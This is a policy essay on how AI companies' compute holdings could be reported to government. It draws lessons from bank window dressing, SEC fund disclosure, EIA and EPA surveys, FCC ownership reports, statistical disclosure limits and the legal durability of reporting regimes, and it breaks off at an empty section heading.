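Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, used confidential daily records of a $1.7 trillion part of the US repo market from July 2008 to July 2014. Non-US banks cut their borrowing by an average of $170 billion before each quarter-end, about a tenth of the market, and borrowed again when the new quarter began. These banks reported only their quarter-end figures, while US banks, which also reported quarterly averages, hardly reduced their borrowing.

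Lenders might have caused the drop by withdrawing their money, so Munyan compared how much the same lender lent to different banks, and concluded that the banks were responsible. Earlier researchers had found a mild effect at most, but some of them had used quarterly data, which can't show a drop that lasts only a few days.

Economists at the New York Fed found a similar pattern under newer leverage rules, which compare a bank's capital with its total assets. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), US and UK banks calculated most of this ratio from daily averages, while euro-area, Swiss and Japanese banks used the last day of the quarter. In the market where dealers lend to one another, European banks lent a net $33 billion on an ordinary day but less than $0.25 billion at quarter-end. Japanese banks could have done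 the same, but their borrowing in the market Munyan studied changed little.

American and European banks differ in many ways besides their reporting rules. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, avoided this problem by studying a rule that affects some banks more than others. Regulators give each of the world's largest banks a score for its importance to the financial system, based mostly on year-end figures. A bank whose score crosses a threshold must hold extra capital, usually equal to another 0.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Banks just below a threshold therefore have the most to gain from looking smaller at year-end.

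The researchers had quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared 15 banks that were usually just below a threshold with the other 55, before and after the capital requirement began to take effect in 2016. Before then, both groups' derivatives contracts dipped by about 5 percent at year-end. Afterwards, the 15 banks cut theirs by about 8 percentage points more than the others, after adjusting for size, business model, capital and country. The researchers estimated the total effect at €30 trillion in face value, or about 5 percent of the world total. Their results for repos pointed the same way but were weaker.

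The €30 trillion figure may be too high. The paper's formula adds the drop from the previous quarter to the rebound in the next one, then divides by the average of those two quarters. A bank that went from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would show a 20 percent drop, though it had shrunk by only 10 percent. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the effect was closer to €15 trillion, though the two groups would still differ.

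In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, told banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar loans alongside their quarter-end figures. In 2024 it proposed using averages for the importance scores too, and Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reported that the Committee preferred daily averages. The best evidence that averages work is still the comparison between banks that report them and banks that don't.

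### How an AI company could do the same

A company can change who has the use of its chips for a day, even though it can't hide the chips themselves. Suppose a developer owns 50,000 accelerators, rents 100,000 more, and lets the lease lapse for the last three days of a 92-day quarter. A count on the last day would give 50,000, while the average for the quarter would be about 147,000. A developer could also switch chips from training to customers' work on the day of the count, to hide how it normally divides its compute.

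An AI company would need a reason to make itself look smaller on the reporting date. Banks do it because holding less capital saves them money. An AI company would have a similar reason if the law capped its share of compute or imposed expensive safety duties above a threshold, but not if its answers only went into a confidential national total. A company trying to raise money might prefer to look bigger that day.

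Averages are harder to manipulate, but in a growing industry they are more out of date. With 2.5-fold annual growth, a quarter's average is 89 percent of the level on the quarter's last day. If the average were published 45 days after the quarter ended, it would be 80 percent of the current level on release and 64 percent just before the next release.

An AI form should therefore ask for both the last-day figure and the quarterly average, as US bank regulators do. Comparing them would also help catch window dressing. A company whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year should have about 12 percent more on the last day of the quarter than its average for the quarter. If the gap were smaller, the agency could ask why. For chips that a company owns outright, the last-day count would usually be enough.

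### The SEC's retreat from monthly publication

Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds report their holdings for every month on Form N-PORT. In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule to speed up both filing and publication. An industry group sued, and the SEC postponed the rule until November 2027. In February 2026 it proposed a slower schedule.

| | Rules in force | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
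| Deadline for each month's data | 60 days after the quarter ends | 30 days after the month ends | 45 days after the month ends |
| Months made public | every third month | every month | every third month |
| Age of the data the SEC receives | up to 5 months | about 1 month | about 1.5 months |

Comments on the SEC's proposed change closed on April 24, and the agency's *Rulemaking Activity* index still listed it as a proposal in September. Because the 2024 rule never took effect, the public still gets required reports of each fund's holdings only once a quarter.

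The SEC's *Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026) gives different reasons for slowing each step. The SEC was worried about errors in filings. Some funds rely on outside firms that deliver data just before the 30-day deadline, and some that invest in private assets don't know their value until three weeks or more after the month ends. The SEC thought another 15 days would reduce errors without making the data much less useful. It doubted that a 60-day deadline would reduce errors much further.

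The SEC feared that outsiders would use a fund's published holdings to copy its strategy or trade ahead of it. It thought this would be easier with twelve snapshots a year than with four, especially as AI tools got better at predicting a fund's next trades. Under the proposal, a fund that started buying a stock on January 1 might not have to reveal it until May 30.

Much of the new evidence for this came from the fund industry, and the SEC was still asking for concrete examples of harm. Many funds seem willing to publish monthly. The SEC cited an estimate that about 56 percent of US stock funds' portfolio disclosures at the end of 2019 were voluntary monthly disclosures.

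AI companies could make the same complaint with some justification. A developer buying chips over several months might have to pay more if sellers could see its stock growing. Monthly filing with quarterly publication would reduce that risk while giving officials recent data. The SEC's concern about errors would also apply, since a developer that rents its chips would depend on its cloud provider for some of the figures.

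In May the SEC (2026) also proposed letting listed companies report twice a year instead of every quarter, which could slow outside estimates of AI compute. If Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue Epoch AI relies on, switched and published nothing in between, a figure with a 45-day lag would equal only 56 percent of the current level by the time the next one came out. Companies could still release quarterly results voluntarily (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2026), and investors would probably press Nvidia to do so.

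### EIA's shorter, more frequent surveys

EIA has surveyed manufacturers' energy use only every four years since 1988. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), it proposed adding a short annual survey for the years in between, because energy use in industry was changing so quickly. EIA would keep the existing survey, which has more than 250 questions. The annual one would have about 60 and would go to 4,500 manufacturing sites. EIA expects each site to spend just under two hours on it, at a cost of about $179.

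A survey every four years would be too infrequent for AI compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a four-year-old figure is less than 3 percent of the current level. But EIA's combination of a long form and a short one would work well on a faster schedule. Large AI companies could report their chips by model every quarter, and their owners, leases and types of customer, which change more slowly, once a year.

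EIA and the SEC are moving in opposite directions partly because they publish different things. EIA will release only totals from the manufacturing survey, and these totals reveal little about any one company, however often EIA publishes them. The SEC releases each fund's holdings, so every extra release gives competitors more information.

### Reporting when something changes

Rules could also require a company to report whenever something important happens, instead of on a fixed date. Listed US companies do this on Form 8-K, usually within four business days of events such as a major acquisition or the departure of a chief executive. Broadcasters must report within 30 days of a transfer.

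For compute, the event could be a 25 percent change since the company's last report, with 30 days to file. A company whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would file about every 89 days, and one whose compute grew tenfold would file about every 35 days. A company whose compute stayed the same would never have to file. The faster-growing company's latest report would always show at least 66 percent of its current compute. With quarterly filing and a 45-day lag, that share could fall to 42 percent.

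Event reports can't be added up into a national total because they describe different dates. If a company files nothing, the agency can't tell whether nothing has happened or the company has broken the rule. The law also has to define precisely which event triggers a report, because a developer might order chips in January, receive them in June and switch them on in September.

Event reports would work best as a supplement to regular quarterly returns, used when control of a large block of chips changes suddenly. Gradual growth can be reported in the next return.

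### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An agency could find out how much annual reporting would miss by collecting monthly figures from the 20 largest companies for a year. It would then check what officials would have missed if they had seen only the December figures, or only the quarterly ones. If no company's share of compute had moved by more than a percentage point or two during the year, annual reports would be enough. If several companies had changed rank between one December and the next, the agency would have good reason to require quarterly reports.

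The same test could show how much time companies need to file. The agency could give half of them 30 days and the other half 45, then swap the deadlines after six months and count the corrections. This would test the SEC's belief that 15 more days make the data more accurate. The companies could also record the hours they spend on each filing, which would show how much time they would save by filing once a year.

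A trial like this couldn't rule out later window dressing, because companies would have no reason to do it while no limit or costly duty depended on the figures. The 15 banks just below a threshold behaved much like the others until the extra capital requirement took effect. If a government later attached a limit or a costly duty to the figures, the agency would have to compare last-day counts with averages again.

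## The dispute over who may see the data

Senators Warren and Hawley recommended that EIA make its data center figures public, but EIA plans to release only totals from Form EIA-872. If a company reported that it uses 300,000 accelerators, 120,000 of them for training, a government could also keep both figures to itself, or publish them late or in part.

| Option | Example | What the public would learn about the company |
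|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | nothing |
| Published totals | Form EIA-872 | nothing, except that its chips are somewhere in a national total |
| Delayed or partial release | Form N-PORT, which the SEC publishes for every third month | that it had 300,000 accelerators, perhaps a year ago |
| Full release by name | EPA's emissions reports | both figures, once the agency had checked them |

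People who want each developer's data published by name don't want to depend on officials to act. If one developer were gaining control of most of the country's compute, a regulator might notice and do nothing, perhaps because the government was one of the developer's main customers. Publication would let journalists, rivals and legislators notice too, and would let outside researchers check the agency's work.

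Companies object that the figures are trade secrets. Rivals could infer from a sudden rise in training compute that a new model was coming, and a cloud company with many idle chips would be in a weak bargaining position if its customers knew. Companies also worry about sabotage. In April 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and a public list of each data center's power connections would help someone plan a similar attack. But publishing the locations of large sites would add little to that risk. Epoch AI already maps 96 of them, and EIA publishes the locations of power plants.

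An agency that asks for comments will probably hear much more from the companies than from anyone else. When EPA proposed its emissions program, it received 766 letters about burning fuel, the largest source of emissions. According to Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, most came from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive, partly because the details could help competitors. Environmental groups sent seven letters and investors sent none.

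### What publication did to emissions

US facilities began measuring their emissions for EPA in 2010, but EPA didn't publish the figures until January 2012. This delay let Tomar separate the effect of publication from that of reporting. Tomar compared the emissions of US industrial facilities from 2010 to 2013 with those of Canadian facilities, which were already in a public reporting program. After publication, emissions at the US facilities fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones. Tomar found no significant change in emissions while the US facilities were reporting only to EPA, though this test relied on estimates of emissions before 2010.

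Tomar argues that managers compared their facilities with similar ones and found ways to improve. Facilities that emitted more per unit of output than their peers later made larger cuts. This pattern appeared only when Tomar compared facilities using data that managers could have seen at the time. The spread of emissions within industries also shrank by 20 to 31 percent. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. But facilities cut emissions more in states whose senators favored action on climate change, which suggests that managers worried about future laws.

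EPA published every US facility's figures at once, so anything else that affected US industry but not Canadian industry from 2012 could have produced the same result. Tomar adjusted for gas prices, economic output and energy efficiency rules, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied power plants, which Tomar had left out. They compared plants in EPA's program with exempt plants, using data on 2,055 plants from 2004 to 2018. Emissions per megawatt-hour fell 7 percent at plants in the program, relative to the others, and 10 percent at those owned by listed companies. The government had already published these plants' emissions in a less convenient form, so the result suggests that making data easier to find can affect emissions even when the data aren't new. The researchers thought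 the larger effect at listed companies was consistent with pressure from shareholders.

But companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants increased emission rates at their exempt plants by 25 to 56 percent, and the improvement disappeared when Yang and colleagues looked at whole companies. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues similarly found that companies in the program reduced their carbon intensity but not their total emissions. Cheap natural gas also complicates the power plant study, because it may have affected large coal plants differently from the small exempt plants.

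AI companies would certainly compare themselves with their peers. Factory managers who learn that rivals emit less have a reason to cut their own emissions, but publishing compute figures might lead AI developers to buy more chips to catch up with rivals. Investors who hope to profit from AI are also unlikely to press a developer to hold less compute. Publication would be more likely to reduce waste, for example if companies could see how much electricity their rivals used for each unit of computing. The power plant study is also a warning about thresholds. If a government published figures only for large sites, companies might move work to small ones.

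### How investors use Call Reports

*The Market Reaction to Bank Regulatory Reports* (Badertscher, Burks and Easton, 2017) tested whether investors respond to a bank's Call Report even though regulators usually release it after the bank has announced its earnings. No public record of the release dates existed and regulators refused to provide one, so the researchers used a data company's daily lists of new reports from January 2012 to March 2014.

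On the day of release and the day after, banks' share prices were 8.4 percent more volatile than usual and trading volume was 8.6 percent higher. A share that normally moved 2 percent over two days would have moved about 2.17 percent. The effect is small, but the reports probably caused it. Regulators sped up publication in 2005, and since then most reports have come out around the 30th day after the quarter ends. Bank shares were unusually active around that day in eight of the nine years from 2005 to 2013, but in none of the five years before.

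The published version, *The market reaction to bank regulatory reports* (2018), attributes some of the market reaction to a schedule on mortgages. So investors valued details they hadn't found in the earnings announcement. The study can't show whether publication made banks safer.

Investors would probably use AI data in the same way, since several of the largest owners of AI chips are listed companies. An agency that published such data should announce the release time in advance. Call Reports appear without notice, which gives an advantage to investors who pay for alerts.

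### Hidden and copied investments

Research on Form 13F provides better evidence for the trade-secret objection. When the SEC agrees to keep a manager's position confidential, it usually does so for up to a year. In August 2007 the hedge fund manager D.E. Shaw filed a blank form and asked the SEC to keep its whole portfolio secret because "copycat investors" were imitating it. The SEC refused, and D.E. Shaw had to list 3,991 positions worth $79 billion.

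*Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues) compares the positions that hedge funds hid between 1999 and 2007 with those they disclosed on time. The hidden positions did better by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points over a year. When the SEC rejected a request and forced a fund to disclose within 180 days, the price of the disclosed shares rose by about 1 percent on average. Prices did not rise significantly when funds disclosed voluntarily after a similar delay.

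The funds therefore seem to have been hiding valuable information, not just embarrassing investments. But they chose which positions to hide, so the difference in returns doesn't show how much they would have lost by disclosing everything on time.

Sean Cao, Kai Du, Alan Zhang and Baozhong Yang looked for direct evidence of copying. The SEC logs who downloads each filing, so the researchers could tell which investment companies had viewed a competitor's Form 13F. The trades of companies that had viewed the filing were about 22 percent more strongly correlated with the competitor's than those of companies that hadn't. The copied positions beat the competitor's other disclosed trades by 5.5 percent a year, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

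Companies that disclosed their holdings did worse when others copied them, especially if the disclosing companies were building up positions slowly. Copiers who viewed the filings sooner did more damage, which suggests delaying publication would help. But companies probably read the filings of competitors whose interests they already share, so some of the apparent copying may be companies making similar choices independently.

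*The impact of portfolio disclosure on hedge fund performance* (Shi, 2017) found that funds' performance dropped after they began filing Form 13F, and that their returns became more like those of similar funds. An earlier version (Shi, 2011) put the drop at about 4 percent a year. Funds have to start filing when they grow past $100 million, and large funds often find it harder to earn high returns, but Shi concluded that the funds' growth could not fully explain the drop.

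Publication may also tempt companies to file false figures. In *Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?*, Cao, Da and colleagues (2025) examined 2,043 corrections that hedge funds made to their filings between 1999 and 2018. The corrected positions earned unusually high returns, equivalent to about 9 percent a year, which would not be expected if all the original errors had been honest. The researchers concluded that some funds had misreported their holdings while still trading, then corrected the filings once secrecy no longer mattered. An AI agency that published companies' figures would need to check them much more carefully than the SEC checks Form 13F.

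Copying a competitor would take longer in AI than in investing. A fund can copy a share purchase in seconds, while a developer that wants to match a rival's order for 100,000 AI chips needs billions of dollars, a building and a power supply. Publishing the number of chips already installed would therefore be less harmful than publishing a fund's holdings. Publishing planned purchases would be riskier, because a rival that learned where a developer was looking for power could outbid it.

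Withholding a single figure can mislead people, too. In August 1997 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, reported its 8 percent stake in Wells Fargo confidentially. Investors who saw only the public form thought Buffett had sold, and Wells Fargo's shares fell 5.8 percent in an hour. An AI agency should mark any figure it withholds, so that nobody mistakes the gap for a zero.

### When a total gives a company away

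Publishing only totals doesn't always protect companies either. EIG's *A New Threat to Economic Data* gives the example of a county with two breweries. If the government publishes the exact number of brewery workers, each owner can subtract their own and learn how many the other employs. In a larger industry where two companies account for nearly all of the total, each can estimate the other's figure the same way.

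Statistical agencies guard against this with the p-percent rule. They withhold a total if

total − largest company − second-largest company < p% of the largest company

The second-largest company can subtract its own holdings from the total, which leaves the largest company's holdings plus those of the smaller companies. If the smaller companies hold very little, the remainder is a good estimate of the largest company's holdings. Two invented industries, each with a total of 100, show how the rule works when p is 15.

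| Holdings | Second company's estimate of the largest | Error | 15% of the largest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 35, 3, 2 | 65 | 5 | 9 | withhold |
| 50, 30, 10, 10 | 70 | 20 | 7.5 | publish |

EIA mainly uses this rule, according to Kinyon's *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews* (2024). The agency sets a different value of p for each survey and keeps it secret, so 15 percent is only an illustration. EIA has also had to consider whether some surveys should have such protection. In its *Disclosure Limitation Policy for Statistical Information Based on Survey Data*, it weighed the risk of exposing one or two large companies against the loss of numerous statistics on alternative fuels.

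A national total for AI compute would probably pass easily. In Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers, the three smallest together used the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. The 15 percent margin for OpenAI, the largest user, would be about 260,000 chips, less than a tenth of that amount.

More detailed totals could easily fail, such as one for a state where two companies own nearly all the chips, or one for chips that Google designed. Withholding the failed total might not be enough. If the agency publishes a total of 1,000 units for three states, and figures of 300 and 600 for two of them, anyone can work out that the third has 100, so the agency must also withhold another state's figure. A detailed survey can lose a great many figures under such rules. Wang (2015), of the Census Bureau, estimated that the rules required withholding about a million figures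 in each sector of the Economic Census, not counting any withheld to protect other figures.

The rule would also need adjusting for AI because cloud companies know how many chips their customers rent. If the second company in the industry with holdings of 50, 30, 10 and 10 rents the two smallest companies their chips, it can subtract their holdings and its own from the published total of 100 and learn that the largest company has 50. The agency should therefore treat a cloud company and its customers as one company when it applies the rule.

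An agency could instead ask the largest companies for permission to publish. FCSM's *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a review by a federal committee of statisticians, describes an Agriculture Department agency that withheld a total if one respondent accounted for 60 percent or more of it, unless that respondent agreed in writing.

Agencies can also add "noise" by multiplying each company's figure by a random number close to 1. The Commerce Department banned this at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in June 2026. It ordered them to prefer "coarsening", such as rounding figures or combining categories, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. In *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) expect the public to get less detail as a result, including on businesses in each county. BEA says that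 combining and rounding figures lets it publish more.

The order doesn't apply to EIA, which is part of the Department of Energy, but it would matter if the Census Bureau ran an AI survey. Adding noise would be a poor solution for a concentrated industry anyway. With thousands of companies, the random changes largely cancel out, but if one company has 60 percent of the total and the agency raises its figure by 10 percent, the total will be about 6 percent too high.

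### Publishing concentration without names

An AI agency could publish the combined share of the largest companies, as the Census Bureau does for the top 4, 8, 20 and 50 in many industries. But the bureau sometimes has to withhold even these figures, according to the notes to its *Concentration Ratios* for 2002.

A four-company share would also reveal very little about an industry with only a few companies. It would be 100 percent whether four companies held 60, 35, 3 and 2 units or 25 each. The antitrust index would distinguish the two cases, at 4,838 and 2,500, but it could reveal more about the largest company than the total would. If the second company knew that the total was 100 units, it could subtract the square of its own share, 1,225, from 4,838 and take the square root of the remainder. The result is 60.1, close to the largest company's actual share of 60. Withholding the total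 wouldn't prevent this, because a company whose estimate of the total was 5 percent too high or too low could still work out the largest company's holdings to within about 4 units.

The agency could avoid this problem by publishing a range. For example, it could report only that the index was above the antitrust agencies' threshold of 1,800.

The Census Bureau's five-year schedule would be too slow for AI. ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025), a study of concentration in the US economy, had to use figures for 2022. But financial accounts are a poor substitute. Researchers at the Federal Reserve (2023) calculated concentration using only listed companies, and their results generally had a correlation below 0.2 with the Census Bureau's. An AI index based on listed companies would miss any large private developer.

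### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The trade-secret objection is weak for anything that competitors already know. Before its first release, an agency could test this by asking firms that sell data on the industry to estimate each company's figures and comparing the estimates with the companies' filings. If the estimates of installed chips were usually within 10 percent, competitors would learn little from the published figures that they couldn't buy. Asking competitors would be less reliable, because a company that wanted secrecy would have a reason to pretend it knew nothing.

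The answer would probably differ by field.

| Field | What outsiders know now | Likely harm from prompt publication |
|---|---|---|
| Location and power capacity of a large site | a good deal, from permits and satellite images | small |
| Number of accelerators each company uses | rough estimates | moderate |
| Division between training and serving | little | moderate, since it could reveal when a new model was coming |
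| Planned purchases | some announced deals | large, since rivals could make higher offers |
| Power connections and cooling controls | little | large, since they could help a saboteur |

Delaying release could solve the problem for some of these fields, such as purchasing plans, which are of little use to a rival after two years. A diagram of a building's power connections may still be accurate after that long. Accelerator counts are a harder case, because a year-old figure can be far too low and still give rivals a good idea of the company's share.

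An agency could test a publication delay on data centers, since they far outnumber large AI companies. It would publish figures for a random half of the sites after 45 days and for the rest after a year. If operators of the first group then paid more for land or power when they expanded than operators of the second, a delay would be worth having. Sabotage is too rare to study this way, so security experts would have to judge which details were dangerous to publish.

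EIA couldn't run this test with the answers to Form EIA-872. According to Kinyon, CIPSEA doesn't allow a time limit on confidentiality. Almost 40 other EIA surveys rely on an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act, which does allow one. If the government might want to publish companies' figures after a few years, it has to choose that weaker protection before it collects them.

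## The dispute over legal authority and how long a regime lasts

Companies would have to file reports for years before anyone could tell whether control of compute was becoming more concentrated. People who want AI data disagree about what legal basis would keep the reports coming. An agency could start now under a general power to question companies, as the Commerce Department tried to do in 2024 and the Energy Information Administration is doing for data centers. Congress could pass a specific law, such as the Data Center Oversight Act. Or the government could ask companies to volunteer the figures, which requires no legal authority.

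Setting up a regime under an existing legal power is usually faster than passing a new law, but a later administration can drop it more easily. The five older regimes have very different legal bases, and officials have recently tried to cut several of them back, so their experience is a rough test of how much a regime's legal basis affects how long it lasts.

### How firmly the law fixes each regime

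The table runs from the firmest legal basis to the weakest.

| Regime | What Congress wrote | What the agency can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Call Report | every insured bank must file four reports a year | change most of the questions |
| Form 13F | managers with $100 million must file at least once a year | choose the contents, and any interval from a quarter to a year |
| EIA surveys | EIA may demand energy data from companies | start, change or stop most forms, with OMB's approval |
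| Greenhouse gas reports | the spending law for 2008 told EPA to write a reporting rule | rewrite or repeal most of the rule |
| Broadcast ownership reports | the FCC may regulate broadcasters | waive, rewrite or repeal the rule |

An instruction in a spending law is weak because it mainly governs one year's money. Congress used one to tell EPA to write a rule, and EPA did, but the instruction probably does not oblige the agency to keep the rule. The rule still has some protection, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court can review.

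### The cryptocurrency survey

EIA had broad statutory power to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024, but its survey failed within 37 days. Miners run warehouses full of specialized computers, so they raise many of the same questions about the electric grid as AI data centers do. On January 24, EIA asked OMB for emergency approval to survey them, and OMB agreed within days. The survey covered 82 companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024). The companies had to respond by February 23 and then every month.

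Emergency approval lets an agency skip the usual months of public comment if waiting would cause harm. EIA argued that a rising Bitcoin price might encourage more mining at a time when a cold snap had pushed up electricity demand. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that backed the survey in court, pointed out that EIA already had authority to collect the data and needed the emergency procedure only to go faster.

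Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on February 22. According to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024), they said that miners are among the first customers to cut power use in a cold snap. The next day, a federal judge temporarily barred EIA from requiring answers from Riot or the council's members and from sharing any it already had. The government withdrew the emergency survey three days later and settled on March 1. EIA agreed to destroy all the answers and to seek public comment before any similar survey.

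The case shows the danger of a procedural shortcut, but the judge never decided whether EIA could ask miners about their electricity use. The miners also objected to the survey itself. The council's president complained that the government was demanding sensitive business information, promising to publish it and threatening criminal penalties, according to Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024). Form EIA-872, with its comment period and pledge of confidentiality, should avoid most of these complaints.

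### The FCC waiver

The FCC suspended its regular ownership reports with much less effort. On July 29, 2025, about two months before the filing window opened, Media Bureau staff waived that year's reports in a two-page notice, without a vote by the commissioners. The notice set a new deadline of June 1, 2027, which the FCC could still change, and cited the bureau's suspension of the 2009 reports as a precedent.

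The FCC had earlier asked the public which of its rules to scrap, in a proceeding named "Delete, Delete, Delete." The National Association of Broadcasters replied that the ownership reports were costly and duplicated other filings, and that years of data had not led to any policy, according to the Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Suspends Ownership Report Requirement Until 2027* (2025).

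The broadcasters' argument had some merit. *FCC Delays Filing Date for Biennial Ownership Report While Considering Its Value*, an article republished by the Nevada Broadcasters Association, explains that companies already describe their owners when they apply to build or buy a station, and that any change of control needs the FCC's prior approval. The biennial report doesn't trigger a review, but it is the only one that records owners' race and gender. The Trump administration opposes the affirmative action policies that this data might have supported.

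A month after the waiver, UCC Media Justice (2025) and civil rights groups cited the 2023 ownership figures in a letter to the FCC about its national limit on television ownership. But no official needed the figures for routine work. Communications Daily's *FCC Pauses Broadcast Ownership Data Collection, Signals Upcoming Deletion* (2025) reported that broadcast lawyers saw the waiver as a step toward eliminating many broadcast rules.

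The FCC has since been removing the ownership limits that the reports were meant to help enforce. In August 2026 it voted to repeal its national limit, which stopped any company from owning stations that together reached more than 39 percent of the national audience. It will instead review large deals case by case (FCC, 2026). According to *FCC Outlines 'More Flexible Approach' in Approving Broadcast Ownership Transactions* (Butts, 2026), it is due to vote on December 17 on a similar change to its local limits. The FCC can get the owners' details from each deal's application, so it will have even less use for a regular list of every station's owners.

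The repeal of the national limit is also a warning against relying too heavily on Congress, because even a binding limit set by Congress may have to be defended in court. Communications Daily's *Broadcasters Push Deregulation, Public Interest Groups Urge FCC to Follow APA* (2025) reports that unions and public interest groups told the FCC it couldn't repeal the limit because Congress had set it in 2004. The FCC repealed it anyway. A coalition led by the advocacy group Free Press has asked a federal appeals court to block the repeal (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*).

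### The greenhouse gas program

EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the greenhouse gas program, and it still hasn't finished. In September 2025 it proposed dropping 46 of the program's 47 categories of filer, and by November 3 it had received more than 50,000 comments. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March 31 to October 30 and said in the Federal Register that it expected to finish the main rule by July, but it missed that date. On October 8 it postponed the reporting deadline again, to March 10, 2027, and invited comments only after making the change (EPA 2026).

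Companies are still legally required to report, but no annual report has come due since May 30, 2025. If EPA makes no further changes, they will owe their 2025 figures on March 10 and their 2026 figures three weeks later. An agency can stop collecting data without repealing the rule if it can keep postponing the deadline.

EPA treated the 47th category, oil and gas, differently, probably because of a specific statute. Most of the program relies on section 114 of the Clean Air Act, a general power to ask polluters for information. In 2022 Congress added section 136, which charges large oil and gas sites for excess methane and uses their reports to calculate the charge. The charge covers nine of the industry's ten segments. EPA proposed to end reporting for the tenth, local gas distribution, but only to suspend it for the other nine until 2034, when the charge is now due to begin. So even with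 the statute, those nine segments wouldn't have to report in the meantime.

EPA estimates that its proposal would save $303 million a year. The South Carolina Attorney General, who supports repeal, cited an EPA estimate that companies have spent more than $1.5 billion on the program. That is roughly $12,000 a year per filer. The attorney general also argued that EPA had hardly used the data in its climate rules. EPA told Manufacturing Dive that the program had "no material impact" on improving health or the environment.

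Many of the companies that bear these costs still asked EPA to keep the program. According to the National Security Archive (2026), ExxonMobil, Shell, the main oil and gas trade groups and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were among those that asked. The Chamber had objected to much of the Commerce Department's AI proposal. The American Gas Association uses the official figures to show investors and customers that leaks have fallen. The American Petroleum Institute said the data support claims for tax credits such as those for carbon capture. BKV, a gas producer, argued that a consistent federal system gives American energy companies credibility abroad, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans and fossil fuel industry ask Trump EPA to keep emissions reporting*.

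The industry wasn't unanimous. Continental Resources, the oil company founded by Harold Hamm, wanted the program ended, and Ohio's oil and gas association wanted it made voluntary.

Some of the program's defenders were also lobbying EPA to relax the 2024 methane rules that would have raised their reported emissions. Companies that use official figures to protect their reputations will defend a reporting regime, but not necessarily its accuracy. AI reports could gain similar supporters. A cloud company might like having an official capacity figure to show customers, but it would probably fight a new method that cut the figure in half.

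### State replacements

Several states collect emissions data themselves. New York adopted a rule in December 2025, partly to protect against repeal of the federal reporting rule, and its first reports are due in June 2027. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* explains that California, Colorado, New York, Oregon and Washington have protected their rules from changes to EPA's, mostly by adopting EPA's methods as they stood on a specific date. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities refers to EPA's methods without specifying a date, so a federal repeal could make it useless.

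State reports can't easily replace a national total. Texas emits more than any other state but has no reporting rule of its own. New York measures methane's warming effect over 20 years, while EPA uses 100, so a site that leaked 1,000 tons of methane would report the equivalent of about 84,000 tons of carbon dioxide to New York but 28,000 to EPA. Iowa and Missouri have also sued to overturn New York's rule.

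A patchwork of state reporting rules would work even worse for compute, because AI work moves between states more easily than a factory does. A developer based in California could rent chips in Texas from a company in Virginia. If each state counted only the chips inside its borders, nobody would have the developer's total. If each state instead counted all chips owned or used by companies based there, the same chips could be counted twice. A state also generally can't demand reports from a company with too little connection to it.

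The University of Texas at Austin is developing the Open GHGRP, a voluntary substitute for the federal program. Its success will depend on who joins. EPA's earlier voluntary methane program, Natural Gas STAR, had extremely low participation, according to the National Security Archive.

### Whether statutes or users keep a regime going

Form 13F and the Call Report have continued without long interruptions or mass exemptions. Statutes require both filings, and both have users who rely on them. Listed companies objected when the SEC tried to exempt 89 percent of managers from Form 13F, and the FDIC uses Call Reports to set insurance premiums.

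| | Officials or companies use the data routinely | Few of them do |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute requires the reports** | Call Report and Form 13F: continuing | – |
| **Agency chooses to require them** | EIA's main energy surveys: continuing; greenhouse gas reports: postponed | broadcast ownership reports: waived; cryptocurrency survey: withdrawn |

The bottom row of the table suggests that having users helps a reporting program last. The greenhouse gas program and the ownership reports both depended mainly on agency rules, but FCC staff suspended the ownership reports with a two-page document, while EPA has spent more than a year and a half on the greenhouse gas program, which many of its own filers defend. EPA's separate treatment of oil and gas suggests that statutes also help. The table has no example of a report that the law requires but nobody uses, which would be the best test of whether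 a statute is enough by itself.

Politics could explain some of the pattern. The Trump administration opposes the climate and diversity policies that the greenhouse gas and ownership reports served, but has no similar objection to supervising banks. An AI reporting regime would be similarly vulnerable if it depended on one administration's AI policy, as the Commerce Department's proposal did.

The law probably has more effect on how easily officials can end a reporting regime, while the people who use its data have more effect on whether officials want to end it. If Congress created an AI return, it should therefore give some official a reason to use it every quarter. For example, it could require antitrust agencies to check each company's share of compute before allowing a merger, much as bank regulators check each bank's share of deposits. Congress should also limit how long an agency can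 postpone a deadline.

### Powers the US government already has

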